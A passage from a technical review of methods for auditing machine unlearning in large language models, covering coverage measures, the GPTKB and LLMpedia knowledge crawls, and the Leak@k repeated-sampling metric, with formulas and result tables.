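*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research up to August 2026 and compared selected evaluations in detail. The researchers judged that none of the compared evaluations that tested a trained model on its own, including WMDP and MUSE, had a qualifying audit of coverage. The comparison did not include every evaluation in the field.

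By coverage, the survey means the share of the places and routes through which information could survive or resurface that someone has tested. Besides the model's weights, these can include document stores, saved answers and an AI agent's memory. The formula is

coverage = Σ w_p z_p / Σ w_p

where p is a route on the list, w_p is its weight, and z_p is 1 if the tests for that route are complete and 0 otherwise. An audit could ask about every fact and still have low coverage in this sense if the product also retrieves facts from a database that nobody checked. As with LUCID, the result depends on a list that may itself be incomplete.

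In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026), coverage instead means the range of deletion requests that a method can fulfil. A method with full coverage could remove any requested item and preserve the rest. The researchers mainly used a toy dataset that pairs every colour with every shape, so that retraining a model without each pair would be practical. They counted a pair as covered if their test flagged its deletion at least 90% of the time and raised a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when any other pair was missing.

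Retraining covered all 256 pairs, while the best alternative in the main comparison covered 16.5% on average. Five of 28 other configurations also reached full coverage after longer training, although the paper's abstract describes retraining as the only method that does.

The same experiments show that an evaluator can miss a real deletion. Luo and colleagues analysed outputs from models retrained without one colour-shape pair. Counting colours and shapes separately did not reliably identify a single deletion, because a model that has never seen a red circle still produces other red shapes and other circles. Counting the pairs in the same outputs identified every deletion.

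They also prove a limit on how far an evaluator can condense its observations. Suppose it reduces a model's behaviour to d numbers and computes a weighted sum of them for each of n items. Each sum must reach at least a when its own item is missing and stay within b of zero when any other item is missing. With ρ = b/a, the evaluator needs

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For 256 items and ρ = 0.1, that means at least 73 numbers. When a request covers several items, a score based on only one of them can also make a partial deletion look complete.

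The proof concerns this kind of score, but the colour and shape experiment suggests a rule for checking articles. To find out whether a model still knows how technical terms relate, a checker has to examine the claims that connect them, because counting the terms would be like counting colours and shapes separately.

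## GPTKB: crawling a model for the facts it can state

Crawling a model means asking it for facts about one name, then asking about every new name in its answers. This requires neither a list of questions nor the texts the model was supposed to forget. Researchers in Dresden and their collaborators have used this method to build GPTKB, a series of databases of what particular models can state. *Epistemic Twins* (2026), a position paper from the same group, proposes using such databases to audit models. All the crawls so far have used ordinary models, not unlearned ones.

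### Following one name to the next

In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) crawled GPT-3 for facts. For each entity (a person, place or other thing), they asked which relations applied to it, such as "place of birth", and then asked for the answer to each. Their prompts included example questions that the model had got wrong, with "Don't know" as the answer. They also repeated the questions with alternative names and wordings.

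On 100 test entities, these precautions raised the share of correct facts in two-step crawls from 43% to 82%. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two steps because each step costs more than the last and one invented name can lead to a branch of invented facts. They could not tell what share of GPT-3's knowledge they had found, because nobody has a complete list of it.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, simplified the procedure so that it could run on a far larger scale:

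1. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about the starting entity, as subject-predicate-object triples such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
2. Have the model pick out the objects that are named entities, leaving aside dates, numbers and descriptive phrases.
3. Put the new names in a queue.
4. Ask about each name in the queue in the same way, until the queue is empty or the operator stops the crawl.

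Hu and colleagues started the crawl from Vannevar Bush, an engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. By the time they stopped it at the tenth layer, they had asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million of them.

Later crawls used larger models. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) crawled GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) crawled GPT-5.1 in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, using a method that merges different names for the same thing. The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000 sampled facts that an automated check against web pages judged true.

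| Model | Entities | Facts | Time | Cost | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | 27 hours | $3,500 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | 18 days | $14,136 | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | 70 days | $6,992 | 92.8% |

Accuracy probably did improve, but the percentages are not strictly comparable. The check rated another 61% of GPT-4o-mini's facts as plausible and only 7% as false, whereas it rated 19.5% of GPT-4.1's as false. The judge of GPT-5.1's facts also had a short description of each subject. *GPTKB 2.0*, a companion paper (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the share judged true fell to 80% without the descriptions.

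The size of a crawl is only a lower limit on how many facts the model can state, partly because the answers depend on the prompt. The GPTKB prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts for popular subjects and 5 to 10 for obscure ones. In the first crawl, 860,000 entities had 10 facts. For some of them, the model may have stopped at 10 because the prompt mentioned that number, even though it could have stated more.

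### What a general crawl passes over

Early attempts at GPTKB strayed into translations and ordinary vocabulary, so Hu and colleagues limited the crawl to named entities. The prompt tells the model to return an empty list for anything else. This works well for people, films and cities, but it can exclude processes and general concepts, which make up much of a technical field.

The GPT-4.1 crawl suggests how much this could matter. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of 1,000 entities from the crawl by subject and put 60% in the humanities, 24% in the arts and 0.2% in science. GPT-4.1 does well on science exams, so the crawl is evidently a poor measure of how much science it knows. Limiting a crawl to one topic would correct the proportions but would still miss the concepts that the rule leaves out.

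A crawl can also record that A is married to B but miss that B is married to A. Only 16% of the statements about spouses in the GPT-4.1 database had a matching reverse statement. Ghosh and colleagues asked the model directly for 100 of the missing ones. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and made up an answer in the rest.

### Ten runs of the same crawl

Nobody repeated the large crawls, so it was unclear how much of their output was due to chance. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) addressed this with crawls small enough to run many times. They added an instruction to stay on a single topic and ran crawls on three topics: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. They crawled each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, using the same prompt and starting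 entity each time and setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

The Babylon runs were similar in size, with an average of about 1,670 entities and 11,671 facts each. Their contents differed much more. Giordano and Razniewski compared each pair of runs by Jaccard similarity, the number of entities in both runs divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

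The average for Babylon was 0.33. It is easy to read this as a third of the entities recurring, and the paper does so in places, but a third is the share of the two lists combined. If both runs have n entities and share x of them, then

J = x / (2n − x), so x = 2Jn / (1 + J) = 0.66n / 1.33 ≈ 0.5n

About half of one run's entities (830 of 1,670) reappear in the other. The table applies the same formula to all three topics. Its last column also counts names with very similar meanings, as measured by a program that compares phrases.

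| Topic | Entities per run | Jaccard similarity | Reappear exactly | Reappear exactly or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | 50% | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | 58% | 61% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | 68% | 69% |

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed". The figures only partly support this. Allowing for different wording raises the Babylon overlap by about eight percentage points, but about 40% of the entities in one run still have no close match in another.

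A closer look at two of the runs points to a different cause. The first run contained 1,060 entities that were missing from the second, and only 152 of them had a close match there. Giordano and Razniewski traced 20 of the missing entities by hand:

- Ten were missing because the second run never reached the entity that had led to them.
- Five were there under a slightly different name.
- Three were missing because the model left out the fact that had led to them.
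- Two appeared as plain text, because the model had not classed them as named entities.

In the most common case, then, the second crawl probably never included a query about the entity. Omitting one entity early in a crawl can also exclude all the entities that would have been found through it.

Two of the ten runs gave the same seven facts about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, and the other eight gave none. All ten runs covered the goddess Ereshkigal, with at least ten facts each time. Hammurabi, the starting entity, also appeared in every run, but the number of facts about him ranged from 14 to 40.

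Individual facts recurred less often than entities. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 distinct facts, of which 1,160 appeared in every run and 32,461 in only one. The average run contained 22% of the total. These counts treat a reworded fact as a new one, so they exaggerate the differences, but one crawl clearly misses much of what ten can find.

Obscure entities were the least likely to recur across runs. Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. For Babylonian entities with no Wikidata entry, the Jaccard similarity was 0.22, and 49% had a close match in another run. For the most popular quarter, the figures were 0.51 and 72%. Some of the entities without an entry may have been inventions, which would be unlikely to recur.

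### Changing the starting point, language or model

Giordano and Razniewski then varied one condition at a time, again on Babylon.

| What varied between runs | Jaccard similarity | Close matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Starting entity | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Random word choice (temperature 1) | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.06 | 28.1% |

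The starting entity made almost no difference, which is reassuring for an examiner who does not know where to begin. Ten crawls that each began with a different king, god, object or place agreed with one another as well as ten repeats of the same crawl did.

Changing the language made the most difference. The Turkish crawl found 412 entities and the Russian one 6,016. Machine translation accounts for some of the mismatch in names. The figures for different models cover only the three that finished, with two runs each. Those figures include pairs of runs from the same model, so they probably understate how much the models differed.

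### Crawls that never end

A crawl finishes when the model stops producing new names. All 30 runs in the basic setting finished, and the Babylon runs took about three hours. The Italian, German and French crawls were still running when Giordano and Razniewski stopped them after 96 hours. They had begun producing ever longer versions of the same name, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

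Three of the six models also failed to finish. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 supposed entities and 2.5 million facts about Babylon by the time limit, most of them invented. Some of its entities were made-up Wikidata codes, and one was Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Teuken, a small European model, kept adding a syllable to a king's name, and each version counted as a new entity.

Merging duplicate names should help with the first of these problems. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that does this during the crawl. In three Babylon runs with Llama 3.3, it reduced an average of 1,195 names to 662 entities. Merging also leaves more of the crawl for new material. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski ran Babylon crawls of equal size with and without merging, the crawl with merging found 883 entities that went by several names, and the crawl without it reached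 only 447 of them.

Merging also introduces errors. In a hand-checked sample from GPTKB Studio, 78% of merges were correct. Most of the wrong merges combined related but distinct things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the god Shamash. Because the tool does not query the model about a merged name again, a wrong merge can hide an entity the model could state facts about.

A model that finishes one crawl does not always finish another. The open model gpt-oss-120b completed its Babylon crawls in about an hour in the earlier study, but in the GPTKB Studio tests it hit a six-hour limit both with and without merging. A crawl of a model damaged by unlearning might also keep running without finishing, and a large number of entries would then be weak evidence of what the model knows.

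### Reading a missing fact

An evaluator might crawl a model once before unlearning and once afterwards. If the model behaved like GPT-4.1-mini on Babylon, about half of the original names would be missing from the second crawl even if unlearning had changed nothing, because two runs normally differ by that much. For obscure entities, a larger share would be missing.

The usual way to make crawls more stable, combining several runs and keeping what recurs, would make this problem worse. Giordano and Razniewski recommend this method. When they kept only entities that appeared in all of three runs, close matches between the combined lists rose to 75%. For their published databases, they kept facts found in at least three of the ten runs. This gives a good picture of a model's core knowledge, but it discards all seven facts about the Celestial Bull. In a search for leftover hazardous knowledge,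 a correct fact that appears in only one of ten runs still shows that the model can produce it.

A model may also return nothing about a subject it knows. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, gave the GPTKB prompt to 20 models and compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and web searches. No model stated more than 35% of the reference facts. Some of the rest were probably facts the models had never learned, but two results suggest that the models also left out things they knew:

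- GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training makes it hold back about people.
- Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest. The share of reference facts it stated rose from 17% to 31%, though its accuracy fell from 85% to 77%.

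Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weights at both settings, so most of the extra correct facts must already have been available to it.

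## LLMpedia: a million encyclopedia articles written from memory

LLMpedia crawls a model much as GPTKB does, but the model writes an encyclopedia article about each name instead of listing facts. It is the main published example of mass article generation without search. Saeed and Razniewski collected about 1.3 million articles from three models. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, wrote about 120,000 each. The rest came from smaller runs on single topics. The project's website carries a warning that the articles may be inaccurate.

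### From one article to the next

The main crawl started from Vannevar Bush, like GPTKB's. Every subject goes through the same steps:

1. The model proposes six or seven section headings that suit the subject.
2. It writes the article under those headings and marks links to other subjects, as Wikipedia's editors do. The prompt asks for 50 to 100 links on a famous subject and 15 to 30 on a lesser-known one.
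3. A program standardizes the linked names and drops any that the crawl already has.
4. The model rejects names that don't deserve an article, such as "engineer".
5. A second program looks for names with very similar meanings, such as "Germany" and "Deutschland", and the model decides whether they refer to the same thing.
6. The remaining names join a queue, and each gets its own article in turn.

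GPT-5-mini's articles contained 70.2 million links, which led to only 1.06 million new subjects. Most of the other links repeated names that the crawl had already found. The fifth step alone merged 1,814 variants into "University of Oxford". Removing duplicates can also lose a subject, because two towns that both appear as just "Dresden" count as one.

The crawl stopped before following the links for 84% of GPT-5-mini's subjects, so a million articles is a lower limit on how much the model could have written.

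Which subjects survive depends partly on how well the model follows instructions. Almost half of the names that Llama lost at the fourth step were thrown out because it gave its verdicts on a batch in a form the program could not read, not because it had judged them unworthy. The program then discarded every name in the batch. An unlearned model that has become worse at following instructions might lose subjects in the same way, and its smaller encyclopedia could be mistaken for evidence of forgetting.

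### Why the model must write without search

Search has to be off while the model writes. Otherwise, an unlearned model could paraphrase a web page on a subject it was supposed to forget, and the article wouldn't show whether the knowledge was still in its weights. Saeed and Razniewski used search only to check the finished articles.

The paper contrasts LLMpedia with Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from xAI, which has not disclosed how it produces the articles. One published Grokipedia article contained traces of internal tool calls, which suggests that the system was looking things up. On 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects, Grokipedia's wording was also much closer to Wikipedia's, scoring 0.49 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, while LLMpedia scored 0.26. The similarity is only a hint that Grokipedia looked things up, because a model can memorize Wikipedia pages during training.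 An evaluator needs control over the model's tools to know where the text came from.

Saeed and Razniewski also found LLMpedia more accurate than Grokipedia on these subjects. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of LLMpedia's claims and 79.1% of Grokipedia's. But Grokipedia's articles were nearly four times as long, and the grader took at most ten claims from each article, so the claims from Grokipedia may have concerned more obscure details.

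### Grading one claim at a time

A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, graded a sample of the articles. It first extracted up to ten claims from each article, each stating a single fact and naming the subject. A program then searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's content could not influence the results. The evidence was either the subject's Wikipedia page or up to three pages from other websites, chosen with the help of a scored list of 133 encyclopedias, journals, government sites and similar sources.

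The judge gave each claim one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence states the claim or directly implies it.
- **Refuted:** the evidence contradicts the claim.
- **Undecidable:** the evidence does not settle the matter.

Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1920. A source that gives 1850 refutes the claim, while a source that only describes the bridge's design leaves it undecidable. Without "undecidable" as a third verdict, the judge would have to count missing evidence as an error by the model.

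If N is the number of claims, of which s are supported and r are refuted, then

supported share = s / N

precision = s / (s + r)

Precision ignores undecidable claims, so a model's precision can be very high even if nobody can check many of its claims. GPT-5-mini's precision was 97.1% on a random sample of articles, although Wikipedia supported only 68.4% of its claims.

A human annotator checked 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of the "refuted" ones and 93.9% of the "undecidable" ones. The figures for refuted claims are inconsistent, because 81.8% of 33 is 27, but the annotator labelled only 24 claims as refuted. Another 30 checks, on verdicts based on other websites, were too few to conclude much from.

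Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's mistakes largely cancel out, because the annotator counted 37 supported claims where the judge had counted 33. That works for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but in the actual results supported claims are more than twice as common as undecidable ones, so mistakes about them matter more. Applying the annotator's agreement rates to the actual mix lowers the supported share from 68.4% to roughly 60–62%. This correction is rough because it depends mainly on four disagreements, but it suggests that the judge marked somewhat too many claims as supported.

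### Obscure subjects are harder to check

Wikipedia had pages on 567 of the 1,000 subjects in the random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles. On those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecidable.

Saeed and Razniewski point out that LLMpedia's supported share, 68.4%, is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU. We can't infer much from this gap about how often GPT-5-mini is wrong, because the supported share counts every undecidable claim against the model, whereas MMLU has an answer key.

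They also sampled articles by their distance in links from Vannevar Bush. All percentages of claims in the table are for subjects with a Wikipedia page.

| Links from the start | Subjects on Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
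| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

As the crawl moves away from its starting point, the supported share falls and the undecidable share rises by almost as much. The first row covers only ten articles, but the trend is clear without it.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model makes no more false claims about distant subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover everything it knows. The low share of refuted claims does not establish this, because Wikipedia pages on obscure subjects tend to be short, and a short page contradicts fewer invented details. If the model invents a subject, Wikipedia will usually have no page on it, so claims about it will not appear in the table.

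Saeed and Razniewski are more cautious in their later paper. They write that undecidable claims may be obscure knowledge or plausible inventions, and that "the evidence cannot tell". They also warn that the crawl can produce articles about things that don't exist.

At least some undecidable claims are true. Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims from an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the other six were undecidable from it. Other websites supported five of those six.

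Many claims about subjects without a Wikipedia page could not be verified even with other websites. Of the 433 such subjects in the random sample, 311 had usable evidence elsewhere. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims about those 311 subjects, refuted 0.6% and was insufficient to decide the other 41.8%. These percentages exclude the remaining 122 subjects, which may include the most obscure and the invented ones.

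### Three models with different subjects

To compare the models, Saeed and Razniewski took the first 120,000 subjects from each crawl. Only 20,417 subjects appeared on all three lists, which is about 17% of each list and 7.3% of the distinct subjects across all three.

LLMpedia interprets the low overlap between the models' lists as a real difference in what the models know, and argues that earlier repeat runs rule out chance. But in the GPTKB repeat runs on Babylon, about half of the names in one run were missing from the next, even with the same model and prompt. Chance could therefore explain much of the difference between the lists.

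The cut-off at 120,000 articles is another likely cause. DeepSeek's crawl had found about 396,000 subjects when it stopped, and Llama's about 498,000, so most of their subjects never got an article. A subject missing from DeepSeek's articles might still have been in its queue. Asking each model to write about subjects that only the others had reached would be a better way to compare the models' knowledge.

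The models' articles were more verifiable on the subjects they shared:

| Model | Supported, subjects shared by all three | Supported, sample from the model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79.1% | 64.5% |

Wikipedia also had pages on more of the shared subjects, 94% against 71–72%, so they were probably better known. An evaluator who checked only subjects that several models shared would overestimate how verifiable the articles are and miss many of the obscure subjects where specialised knowledge is likely to be.

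For the same reason, a model from another family would make a poor reference model for an unlearned one. The two models' lists would differ greatly even if unlearning had done nothing.

### Writing is cheap and checking is not

Saeed and Razniewski's detailed accounts show that they spent about $3,500 on commercial models, including trial runs and grading, though in one place they call this sum the cost of generation. It excludes computing time for DeepSeek and Llama, which ran on the researchers' own machines. Even if all of it had gone toward GPT-5-mini's articles, each would have cost about a third of a cent. By comparison, WMDP's questions cost more than $200,000.

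The low price included little checking. The published audit includes 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects, so more than 99% of the articles went ungraded. The others were only partly graded, because the audit averaged about ten claims per subject. GPT-5-mini's articles averaged nearly 900 words in the comparison between models, and an article that long usually contains far more than ten facts.

A sample is enough to estimate the accuracy of a million articles. It is less useful for finding out whether any hazardous knowledge remains, because the important claim may be in an article nobody graded, or in a graded article but not among the ten claims. Someone would have to check every article for hazardous material, and would probably need experts to check specialised fields properly.

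### What an article leaves out

LLMpedia generates each article only once and grades only the claims that appear in it. Saeed and Razniewski suggest that repeated attempts would recover more of a model's knowledge, at a much higher cost.

Calderon and colleagues included GPT-5-mini in their work on stored and recalled facts, which gives some idea of how much one attempt could miss. The model had stored 82.8% of the test facts but could reliably recall only 43.8% without extra reasoning time, rising to 67.3% with it. LLMpedia ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning.

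Rare facts are especially easy to miss. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read ones. Without extra reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

In a smaller LLMpedia trial, a higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5-mini's refuted share from 4.5% to 8.2%, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to speculative detail. Having the model write a fact sheet before each article raised the supported share from 89.5% to 93.0%. The trial measured the articles' accuracy, so it does not show whether either change brought out more of the model's knowledge.

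Besides recalling facts, a model writing an article has to organize the material, decide what to include and keep the text coherent, and any of these extra tasks could affect which facts appear. Splitting the finished article into claims makes it easier to check, but cannot recover facts the model left out.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) measured this effect directly in 16 small and medium-sized models, using 600 topics. Each model answered five factual questions on a topic separately, then answered a longer request that combined all five. For about a quarter of the facts, the model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and the separate answer was usually the correct one.

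Accuracy in the longer answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Part of that decline may be because later questions tended to ask about more obscure details. The comparison between separate and combined questions avoids this problem because both ask for the same facts.

In the topic runs, Saeed and Razniewski told the models to write from a conservative, left-leaning or scientifically neutral point of view. When the point of view changed, GPT-5-mini's articles on the same subject had almost no section headings in common, but their precision changed little. An accurate article can therefore omit a fact that the same model would include if prompted slightly differently.

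### Applying the method to an unlearned model

Saeed and Razniewski did not test any unlearned models, so any conclusions about such models drawn from LLMpedia are inferences. The method's main attraction is breadth. GPT-5-mini produced a million subjects from one starting name, and more than 40% of those sampled had no Wikipedia page. Someone writing test questions from Wikipedia would have missed those subjects.

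A crawl of one technical field is less certain to be as broad. The main crawl, like GPTKB, excludes general concepts. The topic runs relax this rule slightly, but the model is still asked for mostly named things, with at most three broad concepts per article. Each topic run also began from a prepared list and produced only about 1,000 articles. The detailed accuracy results for these runs cover three historical topics: ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia.

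Omitting a fact, even across thousands of articles, would prove little about whether unlearning worked, because the model might have withheld the fact or failed to recall it. Nonsense would not be conclusive either, because ordinary models sometimes produce it too. For example, Saeed and Razniewski report that DeepSeek's article on Babylon broke down into endless repetition.

Grading would also be weakest for specialised claims, which matter most in this test. These claims are more likely to be undecidable, and the LLMpedia program could not read paywalled journal articles. Suppose unlearning lowered the supported share from 60% to 40% and raised the undecidable share by the same amount. The model might have lost real knowledge and started inventing details, or it might have switched to true details that the judge could not check. Precision could stay near 97% in both cases.

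Splitting articles into single claims also has the same weakness as LUCID's triples, because a judge who sees each step of a procedure separately may not notice if the model has connected the steps incorrectly.

The articles would themselves be dangerous if the unlearning had failed. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) give some indication of the risk in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They removed the answer options from WMDP's biology questions and had several versions of a 14-billion-parameter model write free-form answers. They counted an answer as hazardous if any of three AI judges found hazardous detail in it that someone could act on.

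| Version of the model | Correct answers | Answers flagged as hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| After RMU | 8.4% | 13.8% |
| After NPO | 2.5% | 16.9% |

After NPO, the model almost never answered correctly, yet at least one of three judges flagged about one answer in six for hazardous detail. Some of that detail may have been invented and useless, and counting an answer when only one judge flagged it probably produced false alarms. Still, the results suggest that a wrong answer can contain hazardous material, so an evaluator could not assume an article was safe because it contained errors. An article also has room for much more detail than an answer to a single question.

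To detect omissions, an evaluator would need baseline articles from the original model. These could be even more hazardous, because that model still has the knowledge.

Saeed and Razniewski publish LLMpedia's articles, prompts and verdicts, so anyone can recheck their results. An evaluator could not safely do the same with articles about weapons, so outsiders would have to trust the evaluator's account of what the articles contained.

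## Leak@k: asking the same question many times

LLMpedia generates each article only once, so it will usually miss a fact that the model would include in one attempt out of fifty. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) points out a similar weakness in most tests of unlearning, which judge a model by a single answer to each question even though it might answer differently if asked again. The paper argues that evaluators should judge the whole range of possible answers, because even a rare leak of something like a password can do serious harm.

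### Greedy decoding and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding method picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the answers vary. Researchers like greedy decoding because it makes results easy to reproduce, but chatbots usually sample.

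Suppose unlearning has lowered the probability of a correct one-word answer from 90% to 10% and raised the probability of a wrong one to 60%. The model seems to have forgotten the right answer under greedy decoding, because it gives the wrong one every time, but it still gives the right answer about once in ten tries under sampling.

In longer answers, one improbable token can be enough to bring out the rest. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked an unlearned model what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. The model was supposed to have forgotten the answer, £45.50. When it wrote the correct price, the first digit had an average probability of only 18%, but the last had an average of 86%. These averages are rough because they cover only two answers.

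Temperature and top-p control how much the answers vary. A higher temperature makes the token probabilities more even. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, top-p usually mattered more. With p at 0.2, asking more often barely increased leakage on one benchmark, even at a high temperature, probably because a single token often has more than 20% of the probability and is then the only one that can be sampled. A clean result at such settings is weak evidence that a downloaded model won't leak, because its user can choose other settings.

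### Putting a limit on the leak rate

Scholten and colleagues used repeated sampling to calculate how high the leak rate could plausibly be. The evaluator samples n answers to a question, counts how many leak, and computes an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

For scores between 0 and 1 instead of a simple yes or no, they give another bound:

P(X > x) ≤ (share of the n answers that score above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

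Here X is the score of the next answer, x is the amount of leakage the evaluator will accept, and α is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 1,024 answers and α at 5%, the square root adds 3.8 percentage points to the bound even if none of the answers leak. The bound is loose partly because it holds for every x at once.

They applied the yes-or-no bound to a Llama 2 model that other researchers had tried to make forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the unlearning had worked. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The true rates may be lower, because the bound also allows for the uncertainty of a limited sample.

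The proposed remedy was to train the model to give less varied answers to questions about the forget set. This makes the forgotten answer harder to sample, but the answer may still be stored in the weights.

### TOFU and its reference model

Both teams ran experiments on TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *TOFU*. It contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors invented with GPT-4. Experimenters train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model should not have learned about them anywhere else. A reference model is easy to make, because experimenters can train another copy of the starting model on only the remaining authors.

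TOFU's main measure of forgetting, forget quality, uses this reference model. For each question, it compares wrong answers with a reworded version of the right one:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the right answer

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. A value near 0 means the models clearly differ, and a value near 1 means the test found little sign of a difference. With two forgotten authors there are only 40 questions, so a high value could also mean the test was too small to detect a modest difference.

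Maini and colleagues already warned that greedy decoding can create an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model starts answering wrongly but still assigns the right answer as much probability as before.

### The most revealing of k answers

Leak@k measures how much someone could learn by asking the same question k times:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

Each S is the score of one answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete leak, and E means the expected value. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among the k answers. If scores can only be 0 or 1, it is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks.

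To estimate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and considered every group of k that they could pick from them. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

leak@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak.

Suppose 2 of 200 answers leak:

- **One answer:** 1 − 198/200 = 1%.
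- **64 answers:** 1 − (136/200) × (135/199) = 53.9%.

In the second calculation, each group of 64 answers leaves out the other 136, and the product is the probability that both leaking answers are among those 136. A question that looks safe when asked once can therefore be more likely than not to produce at least one leak when asked 64 times.

For scores between 0 and 1, the estimate is the highest score in each possible group of k answers, averaged over all groups. This is steadier than sampling a single group.

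### How much the models leaked

The main TOFU experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 400 questions about 20 authors the model was meant to forget. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows leak@k in percent, with temperature and top-p both set to 1. Its last column shows the average score on questions the model should still answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers | Retained questions |
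|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 | 36.9 |
| Reference model | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| NPO with less varied answers | 24.6 | 51.4 | 76.4 | 37.7 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 60.2 | 37.7 |
| PMC | 1.0 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 39.7 |

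Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. However, the reference model, which never saw the forgotten authors, still "leaked" on 62.2% of the questions within 128 tries. Those leaks must be guesses or mistakes by the judge. Some TOFU answers are easy to guess. For example, one question asks where an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City.

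Compared with the reference model, gradient difference and NPO seem to have left some knowledge behind. BLUR-NPO and LoUK scored below the reference model at 128 answers, so their totals alone are not evidence of remaining knowledge. Both could still have leaked facts that the reference model would never guess, but the totals don't separate those facts from lucky guesses.

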